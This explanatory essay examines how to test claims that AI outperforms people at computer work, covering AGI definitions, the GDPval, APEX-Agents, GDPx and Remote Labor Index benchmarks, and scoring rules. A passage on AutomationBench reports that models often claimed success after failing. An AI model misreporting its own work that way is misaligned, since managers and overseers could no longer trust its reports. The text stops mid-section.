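# Does AI outperform people at all computer work? How to test the claim, and why it is hard to verify

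## What it would mean for AI to outperform people at computer work

Computer work is work whose inputs and results pass through a computer, so a remote worker could in principle do it. Examples include bookkeeping, programming, translation, contract drafting and customer support by chat. Nursing and plumbing are mostly not computer work. In September 2026, OpenAI advertised a new AI system with the words "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." The claim that AI now does such work better than people goes further, and whether it is true depends heavily on how it is stated.

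### How AI does an office task

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a large neural network that learns its behaviour from text, images and other data instead of following a programmer's rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were both frontier models in September 2026.

A model by itself only turns input into output. To do work, it runs in a loop as an agent, taking an action such as running code or clicking a button, receiving the result, and then taking the next action. The software around the model is called the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can use, what it retains between requests, and how much of the earlier work remains in its input.

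Suppose a manager asks an agent to turn a folder of invoices into a spreadsheet of what each supplier charged last quarter, and to flag anything odd. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to list the files, and the harness runs it and returns the names. Next the model writes a short program to extract dates, suppliers and amounts. The program fails on two scanned invoices, so the model requests them as images and reads the figures from those. One invoice is missing from the folder but is available on a supplier's website. To retrieve it, the harness supplies a screenshot, and the model outputs the position to click and the text to type. Finally, the model writes the spreadsheet, checks the totals and sends the manager a note.

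Two of the suppliers had almost the same name. If they were different companies and the model merged them, the totals are wrong but the file looks finished, so the manager will find the error only by checking.

Operating the screen in this way is called computer use. *Computer Using AI is Solved* (Furze, 2026) describes it as a combination of writing code and reading screenshots. Anthropic's first version, in October 2024, ran only inside a virtual computer with a few applications. By September 2026, such agents were working directly on people's own machines. For example, the software vendor ChatPRD had Astra take over a messy existing image-processing workflow. The agent imported new pictures, chose the image model, wrote the prompts and produced three source images, while a human designer kept final approval.

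Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Comparing a model with people also requires a human baseline, the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.4 had completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, against a listed human baseline of 72.4%, according to SiliconSnark's *Computer-Use Agents, Explained* (2026). The model did outscore people on these tasks, but the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. The people failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and someone who uses the same software every day might well have failed fewer.

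### What the claim leaves open

"AI outperforms people at computer work" doesn't specify, among other things, how much of the work it means. The weakest reading, that AI is better at *some* tasks, has been true for decades, since a spreadsheet adds faster than any accountant. A single exception would refute the strongest reading, that AI is better at *every* task. Press coverage of Astra's launch varied on this point when defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with human-level ability across the board. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gave OpenAI's earlier definition as doing *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. According to a third report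 that day, OpenAI defined AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, without mentioning work. Even "most" is ambiguous, because it could mean most tasks by number, most working hours or most wages, which are different amounts of work.

A task is one piece of work with a result, while a job is the changing bundle of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds. A bookkeeper reconciles accounts, but also chases missing receipts, knows why last year's figures look strange, and is responsible for the result. An AI that does each task well may still not do the whole job well, partly because errors accumulate. If a piece of work has ten steps, each of which goes right 95% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, the whole comes out right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). An agent can beat that figure if it checks its work and corrects early mistakes before building on them.

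Some people state the claim in terms of jobs. A thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a definition of AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". The definition's proponent gave a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027. By one commenter's account, the proponent treated AI actually doing half of those jobs as a separate event and gave it a 50% chance of happening within ten years of AGI. Evidence about employment directly shows only which jobs AI is doing, which may differ from the jobs it is able to do.

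Whether AI outperforms people also depends on which people it is compared with. The median office worker, a qualified professional in the relevant trade and the best living expert are very different standards. Most adults have never drafted a commercial lease, so a model can beat the average person at it and still be useless to a law firm. Published definitions of AGI differ on this point. *A Definition of AGI*, by researchers from some 30 institutions, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses two standards, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI is also capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. For computer work, the qualified professional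 is usually the most useful comparison, because that person would otherwise do the work.

The claim also depends on whether the AI works alone. OpenAI built Astra to fill in routine gaps by itself but to wait for a person's input on consequential decisions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for business customers describes settings that require approval before consequential actions. For many firms that is the sensible way to use it, but the comparison is then between a person and a person with an AI, and the time spent checking counts. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 40 minutes to do a job that takes a person three hours. If checking takes an hour, and one result in five is bad enough that the person must start again, the person spends 1.6 hours on average, so the AI saves nearly half of the labour but does not replace the worker.

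The last choice is how to treat cost. At launch, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for Astra and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. At those rates, a task that takes in two million tokens and produces 100,000 would cost $25, before any discount for repeated input. That is much less than the cost of an afternoon of a lawyer's time, but much more than two minutes of a clerk's. The price per token alone is a poor guide to the cost of a task. The Next Web reported that Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 75% more per task at maximum effort. AI may outperform people "at any cost" years before it does so at a competitive cost, or only months before, given how fast prices fall.

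### One model, several readings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 3, 2026, has enough numbers in it to try the readings on a single model.

Astra meets the claim if the claim means "some tasks, compared with measured people". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a player must work out by acting in them. Running in a harness that OpenAI supplied, Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. These puzzles aren't paid work, but the people it was compared with took the same test.

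The claim fails if it means that AI outperforms people at every task. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, the best result in the table. This was ten points above Claude Fable 5.1 and more than double GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be the best model available for this sort of work, but it still missed more than half of the marks.

The announcement doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people on AutomationBench, because its table has columns for six models and none for humans. Astra's score of 41.4% would be superhuman if skilled office workers scored 35%, but far below human performance if they scored 95%.

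The reading "most tasks, from start to finish" is hard to judge from a partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task done correctly. Astra earned a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to the desktop benchmark with longer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. A model could get that score by finishing 72.6% of the tasks perfectly and making no progress on the others, or by getting 72.6% of the way through every task and finishing none.

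The gap between a partial-credit score and the share of tasks fully completed can be large. In July, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) quoted results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 54.8% with partial credit but fully completed 20.6% of tasks. Newer models have passed both figures, as Clark expected. A manager who wants a finished file cares about the completion rate, but OpenAI's launch table gave only the partial-credit score.

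### How much work is at stake

No official statistic counts computer work. The closest measure is an estimate of how many jobs people can do remotely. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, used US government survey data on what each occupation involves to rule out those that require, for instance, operating heavy equipment or working outdoors. It estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of wages. The share of such jobs was lower in poorer countries.

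This measure of computer work is too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. It includes schoolteachers, who can teach by video but do little of their work by receiving and producing files. It leaves out the hours that doctors, shop managers and police officers spend on records and email. Still, somewhat more than a third of jobs in a rich country is a reasonable rough estimate, and it shows how broad the claim is. A model that outperforms everyone at programming covers only a small part of those jobs.

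### Claims about present systems

OpenAI made the boldest claim about Astra in an advertising post on X, which eChai's *Built with Astra AI* reproduces: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." Taken literally, this covers every task and promises speed, but it doesn't mention quality. The design magazine Creative Bloq soon repeated the line as a description of the product.

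OpenAI was more careful in the announcement itself. It called Astra "the world's best computer use model" and wrote of its "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in demanding professional work. Nearly all the evidence in the announcement compares Astra with other models. Forlini reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did compare it with people, telling reporters that it could get through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". That claim is plausible, but it concerns only speed.

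Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave his personal opinion on AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves," and then "I think we're there". The briefing ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI's official documentation for Astra contains no formal declaration of AGI (NDTV, 2026), so the common summary that OpenAI announced AGI in September 2026 is slightly wrong.

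On September 6, three days after the launch, Leon Furze, an author and consultant on AI in education, published a post titled "Computer Using AI is Solved". In the text, Furze wrote more mildly that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved", and added "I don't think this is Artificial General Intelligence". The claim is about operating software, such as finding a button, filling in a form or moving between programs, and not about whether the contents of the form are right. Furze also did not compare the agents with human workers, so the claim could be true even if AI is not better than people at a job such as accounting.

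Others did not consider the same model AGI. Mike Knoop, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", even though the foundation had just confirmed Astra's record scores. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported on September 16 that Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved. The new institute, which Legg directs with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The directors wrote in its launch essay that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and that they expect those gaps to close soon. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, so Legg had some reason not to call Astra AGI. But Legg's standard is also stricter than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", so a system could meet OpenAI's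 definition without meeting DeepMind's.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, complained in January that AGI had become a term of hype. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) instead proposes a test of computer work. The candidate gets a computer with an internet connection and a set of work tasks over several days, and passes if it does them as well as a skilled professional.

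### Forecasts

These claims often come with forecasts, which are not evidence about what AI can do today. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, or about 2028 or 2029. By AGI, Hassabis means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg's best-known forecast uses a lower standard, minimal AGI. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview Google DeepMind released on December 11, 2025, Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. Both forecasts imply that AGI, as each forecaster defines it, does not exist yet.

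Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closest to the wording of the claim examined here. According to Kanchwala, Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years. That period had not ended by the end of 2026.

Sceptics tend to dispute either the breadth of the ability or the speed of its effects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts the breadth, bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in December 2024 that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases and long programs without bugs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that large economic effects would take decades, because organisations change slowly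 even when the technology works. Their argument could hold even if models improve greatly on benchmarks, but it doesn't show that a model does a given task worse than a person.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that experienced forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead tended to arrive in six to 18. That is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but also to check whether anything they describe in the present tense is true yet.

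### What a checkable claim has to answer

Somebody who says that AI outperforms people at computer work should be able to name the amount of work, the people, the supervision and the price. After that come questions of evidence:

1. Which kinds of computer work do the tests cover, and how much of the work named in the claim is that?
2. When the AI gets a complete project, does it deliver something a client would accept?
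3. Which harness, tools and computing budget produced the score, and does a customer get the same ones?
4. How much human work does the score correspond to, and whose?
5. Who ran the test and graded it, and could the model have seen the answers beforehand?
6. If the evidence comes from mathematics or science, why should it carry over to ordinary jobs?
7. What has changed in workplaces that already use these systems?

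## Which work the tests cover

Nobody can test an AI system on all the computer work in an economy, so researchers test it on a sample and generalise. How far the result applies depends on the test's coverage, meaning what share of the work named in a claim is represented by the test's tasks.

### How to sample an economy's work

O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation, is the closest thing to a full list of work from which testers could draw a sample. For accountants, it lists tasks such as preparing adjusting journal entries. It also lists 41 broader activities that occur across occupations, such as getting information, and has survey ratings of how often workers do each task and how important and relevant it is to their occupation.

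To build a test from O\*NET, researchers list occupations, look up the tasks in each and decide which count as computer work. They weight the occupations by wages or hours, so that work that makes up more of the economy counts for more. Then they write or collect test tasks that match the listed ones.

Each of these choices can change the result. Weighting by wages makes one hour of a lawyer's work at $100 an hour count as much as five hours of a clerk's at $20, so half of computer work by wages may be much less than half by hours. The lists can also be out of date because jobs change and disappear, as *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) acknowledges.

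### How OpenAI built GDPval

The best-known test of this kind, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, health care, finance and government. *GDPval* covers the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, except retail, where it covers four.

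To decide which occupations were digital, the researchers had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not. They gave each task a score, the average of its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, and accepted an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total score. If an occupation had three tasks with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first two were digital, its digital share would be 1.5/2.0, or 75%. This share is not a percentage of working time, because the scores don't measure hours.

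The full list of occupations in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, concierges and recreation workers. OpenAI describes the 60% rule there as a limit on physical work, which may explain why these last three are included. Talking to a patient, for example, is neither manual labour nor computer work. The list leaves out translators, graphic designers and insurance underwriters, who do nearly all their work on a computer.

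Professionals from each occupation, with an average of 14 years of experience, then wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with some reference files, and the finished work that the professional produced. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation.

Brand and Burnham (2026) describe a typical example in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers an Excel file.

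Patwardhan and colleagues report that the average task takes an expert seven hours. The tables in their appendix give higher averages, 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the public set, because a few tasks are extremely long. The median is four hours in the full set and five in the public set, so a typical task takes about half a day.

The grader, another professional from the same occupation, gets the request and two unlabelled results, one from the model and one from the human expert, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In 2025, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

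The comparison wasn't perfectly blind. Grok's output sometimes included the model's name, and graders may have recognised other models by their style. Two graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of that noise, but not any shared bias, such as a preference for attractive formatting. Brand and Burnham noted that outsiders don't know what OpenAI did to make graders judge as a paying customer would.

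### What the scores show

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work. OpenAI usually publishes wins plus ties, which is a higher figure. The table shows the best result in the original September 2025 paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, then two scores that Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026, then the scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

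| Model | Reported in | Wins | Ties | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | not separate | not separate | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 60% | 14% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | not separate | not separate | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | not separate | not separate | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | not separate | not separate | 83.0% |
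| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | not separate | not separate | 84.9% |

A model equal to people would score above 50% in the last column, because that column counts ties as well as wins. Two equally good workers who tie on 20% of tasks would each win 40%, so each would score 60% on wins or ties. In general, if a share *t* of comparisons are ties, a model equal to people would score (1 + *t*)/2. For GPT-5.2, with 21% ties, that is 60.5%.

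GPT-5.2 cleared that mark, with 50% wins and 29% losses. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it must have won more often than it lost unless about 70% were ties, a far higher share than for earlier models. On these tasks, then, the best models of early 2026 outperformed experienced professionals, according to other professionals in the same occupation.

The April scores are old. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed only GDPval-AA, a variant graded by a model, and OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch table altogether. Brand and Burnham had called GDPval the closest to saturation of the three tests they reviewed, meaning the best models would soon score too high to be distinguished by it. Newer models probably do better than GPT-5.5, but GDPval has too little room left above current scores to show by how much.

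A win rate also counts every loss equally, though for many employers the catastrophic failures would matter more than the average result. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate work that GPT-5 had lost on. The experts rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or contained a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human version.

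Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time checking takes. On the public tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert if nobody checked its work. But if the expert checked the result and redid the task whenever it fell short, GPT-5's win rate of 39% made the process only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. For a model whose work the expert accepted 84.9% of the time, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 2.3, with the expert still spending an average of nearly three hours on each task.

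### What a high score implies for an occupation

Suppose tasks like GDPval's make up 40% of a lawyer's working hours, and a model does 85% of this work at least as well as the lawyer. The test then supports the claim for 0.40 × 0.85 = 34% of the hours and provides no direct evidence about the untested 60%. The total could be anywhere from 34%, if the model is worse than the lawyer at all of the untested work, to 94%, if it is at least as good at all of it.

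With coverage *c* and success rate *s*, the true share is between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*). The width of that range depends only on coverage. In the lawyer's case, a perfect score would raise the lower limit from 34% to just 40%, but doubling the coverage at the same success rate would raise it to 68%. Once a model scores 85%, testing other kinds of work is usually more informative than waiting for the last 15 points.

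This calculation treats a share of tasks as a share of hours, which may overstate how much of the work the model can do. If a test has eight tasks of one hour each and two of 16 hours, a model that succeeds only at the eight short tasks has a success rate of 80%, but it has done 8 of the 40 hours of work. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on GDPval, where win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

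The headline score isn't weighted by wages either. OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations but included the same number of tasks from each. Concierges' tasks therefore affect the average as much as software developers' tasks do, even though improvement at programming would matter far more to the economy.

Nobody has measured what share of working hours GDPval represents, but Patwardhan and colleagues compared its 220 public tasks with O\*NET's lists. The tasks covered 26 of the 41 general work activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks (14%). The 1,470 are presumably the tasks listed for the 44 occupations, since O\*NET as a whole has several times as many. The first percentage is much higher because a broad category counts as covered once a single task falls into it, so a coverage figure depends on which categories are counted.

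The 14% probably makes the coverage look worse than it is, because a model that can build one budget spreadsheet can probably build another. But the sample for any single occupation is very small. A model that would lose on 45% of an occupation's tasks would still have about a 5% chance (0.55^5) of losing none of five tasks drawn at random. Among 44 occupations, a couple of such lucky results would be unsurprising, so the public set can't show that a model has mastered a particular occupation.

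For occupations that OpenAI never sampled, the argument rests entirely on their similarity to the sampled ones. Suppose the 44 occupations contain 30% of all computer work and the test tasks represent 40% of that. The tests then cover 12% of computer work, and a success rate of 85% directly supports the claim for about 10%. These inputs are invented, but any realistic values would leave most computer work untested. Some extrapolation is still reasonable. Success at accountants' tasks is good evidence about bookkeeping, which uses similar files and rules, but much weaker evidence about translating a novel or designing a logo.

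### What the sample leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that required communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or much tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down). Because the excluded tasks were not a random selection of each job, a high score on the remaining tasks may not be a good guide to performance on them. Much of the excluded work is still done on a computer. A remote project manager, for example, may spend most of the day in email, chat and video calls, finding out why a colleague is late and persuading another to help.

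Even in the included tasks, someone has already done part of the work by writing the request. The prompt and files contain everything the model needs or specify what it should look for. Professionals rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear as real instructions. But in many jobs, a person has to work out what the task is before anyone could write such a prompt. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who needs to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

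Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this difference by shortening the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed hints such as where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the drop might well be smaller for newer ones. The experiment also left the necessary information in the files, so it didn't test whether a model can find out something only a colleague knows, for example that last year's sales figures include a division the company has since sold.

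GDPval tasks also end when the model delivers its first version. A human analyst often shows a client a draft, learns that the client wanted something else, and revises it. Over a project of several weeks, the requirements may change and early mistakes can affect later work. A few GDPval tasks represent weeks of work, but three-quarters of the full set take a professional eight hours or less.

The selection doesn't always favour the AI. OpenAI's automated screening flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes. Jobs include many tasks like this, from short replies and small corrections to copying figures between systems. Since models did best on the shortest tasks, the sample may leave out some of the work they are best at.

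Brand and Burnham reached a similar view of GDPval and two other tests, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. They expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rose. But they thought the tasks were too self-contained for even very high scores to show that AI could automate whole professions. Instead, they expected people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already did with coding agents.

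APEX-Agents has some of the mess that GDPval lacks. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the model has to find the relevant information among duplicate files, unfinished projects and documents about other clients. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to the mess, because APEX-Agents also uses tasks deliberately made harder for models and grades answers against a checklist instead of a person's work.

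Brand and Burnham's verdict is a judgment rather than a measurement, and models have improved a lot since. But their objection concerns the tasks, so it would apply even to a later model that won every GDPval comparison. Answering it would require a test with ambiguous requests, live colleagues and changing requirements.

### What most other benchmarks cover

GDPval is unusually broad. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, against the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each one to the kinds of work it involved. In a manual check of 90 examples, GPT-5 and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

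The tasks were overwhelmingly in O\*NET's computer and mathematical group, mostly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Some other groups do most of their work digitally but hardly appeared:

| Group of occupations | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

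The pattern was similar for activities. Benchmark tasks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, and very few involved dealing with other people, which nearly every job requires. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, since researchers prefer tasks they can describe in a prompt and check automatically. Developers can also train models most easily on tasks that are easy to check, which makes it risky to generalise from the results.

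One reasonable defence of the focus on programming is that agents do a great deal of office work by writing code, as the agent in the invoice example did, so better programming helps with other jobs too. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields. For example, a model can write flawless code to compare two contracts and still fail to identify which difference would matter in court.

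Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks onto the 41 O\*NET work activities. It finds at least one benchmark for 24 activities and none for the other 17, which are physical or managerial. Even the figure of 24 overstates the coverage. The tests listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include a translation test and MMLU, a set of exam questions on dozens of subjects. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has only two tests, and one is a bar exam for lawyers. Good results on these tests would be weak evidence that a model can care for someone or set a company's strategy.

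### The case against representative tests

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks a representative sample of work is the wrong goal. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the most capable models are especially valuable. They therefore consider it "a mistake" to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or O\*NET's list of occupations.

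GDPx, released on November 2, 2026, covers eleven fields: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, AI alignment, and AI research aimed at improving AI. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate, and insurance. The best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law.

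Kan and colleagues make a good case against relying on GDPval to compare current models. The test dates from September 2025, before agents were in wide use, and its best scores are already so high that it can barely distinguish newer systems. Their argument about value is also plausible, although it is a forecast. If AI's main economic effect comes from designing better chips, a test that gives concierges and chip designers equal space will not capture that effect.

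A test of the most valuable fields can't replace a representative test for judging whether AI outperforms people at computer work in general. Processing housing benefit claims, for example, is computer work that many people do for a living, even if an investor may not care whether AI can do it.

The 12% score is low partly by design. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that would challenge the best models, and they describe the expertise needed to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that such models solve less than 20% of the time. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do only 12% of the work in these fields, or that a typical professional would score higher. Safety filters on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra also account for part of the shortfall, because they sometimes intervene in cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. Kan and colleagues report such interventions only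 in those three fields, so filters don't explain the near-zero scores in finance and law.

GDPx is more useful for testing the claim that AI is better at *every* computer task. If specialists can do the finance and law tasks that nearly every model fails, the claim is false. The high overall scores on GDPval don't contradict this, even though it also includes lawyers and financial analysts. A model may well draft a routine contract better than most lawyers and still fail at the problems clients take to a leading specialist.

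## What happens when AI is given complete projects

A floor plan or tax return that meets most of the customer's requirements may still be unusable. Testers can give partial credit for the parts the AI did correctly, or they can use whole-task acceptance, which counts a project only if the customer would take it as it stands. The scoring rule can affect the published number more than the choice of model does, because the same files can score 65% under one rule and zero under the other.

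### Partial credit and acceptance

Suppose a small firm gives an agent four projects and writes down 20 requirements for each:

| Project | Requirements met | Why the firm rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Product brochure | 10 of 20 | Half the pages show last year's prices |
| Sales dashboard | 14 of 20 | The region filter gives wrong totals |
| Contract translation | 18 of 20 | One clause has the opposite meaning |
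| One-minute advertisement | 10 of 20 | The video stops after 20 seconds |

The agent has met 52 of the 80 requirements, or 65%, and the firm can't use any of the four results. The translation has the highest score but may be the most dangerous, since the firm might not notice the reversed clause until there is a dispute. A checklist with one point per requirement gives that clause the same weight as a page number.

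The two rules also respond differently to progress. If the next model meets 19 of the 20 requirements on every project but always fails an essential one, its partial credit rises from 65% to 95% while its acceptance rate stays at zero. If a later model fixes that mistake, partial credit rises only five more points, but the acceptance rate jumps to 100%. Real projects vary in difficulty, so acceptance rates rise less abruptly in practice, but they can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. Partial credit is therefore better for detecting early progress, while the acceptance rate better reflects what a customer can use today.

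Sometimes an agent leaves out something the client needs to know but didn't ask about. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gains if they lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that both dates would satisfy this rule. But it didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale fell through and took another year. A grader who checked only the answer to Anna's question would miss this omission.

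AutomationBench, the test of office workflows on which GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, can be scored by counting only fully correct workflows or by giving partial credit. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* counts a workflow only if it passes every check, and uses partial credit only for debugging and training. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs 657 of the benchmark's private tasks, which span 40 simulated applications such as Gmail and Salesforce. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) defines the headline score as the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any of the business rules. OpenAI's launch table names plain AutomationBench, so Astra's 41.4% is presumably the strict score, which would mean it got about two workflows in five entirely right, a better result than 41.4% with partial credit.

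Zapier also found that models often report success after failing. In one analysis, this happened in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Google's Gemini. Newer models may report their failures more accurately, but with these models a manager couldn't save time by checking only the work the agent had flagged as doubtful.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, uses acceptance as its main measure. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, game development and data analysis. The researchers bought most of the projects, with their briefs and input files, from freelancers who had already completed them. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours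 and $633. Brand and Burnham consider these tasks more realistic than GDPval's, which experts devised for the test.

An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

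The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best before the July update) | 4.2% | 10 |
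| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

In early July, Clark gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, possibly based on only part of the set. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about five percentage points either way. Luck can't explain a rise from six projects to 38, though it could explain why Opus 4.8 did slightly better than GPT-5.5.

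Some of the rise comes from a better test setup. In the July runs, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The default budget was $50 per project, but the testers allowed $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so today's best automation rate is probably higher.

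#### How the projects fail

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. A single piece of work could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

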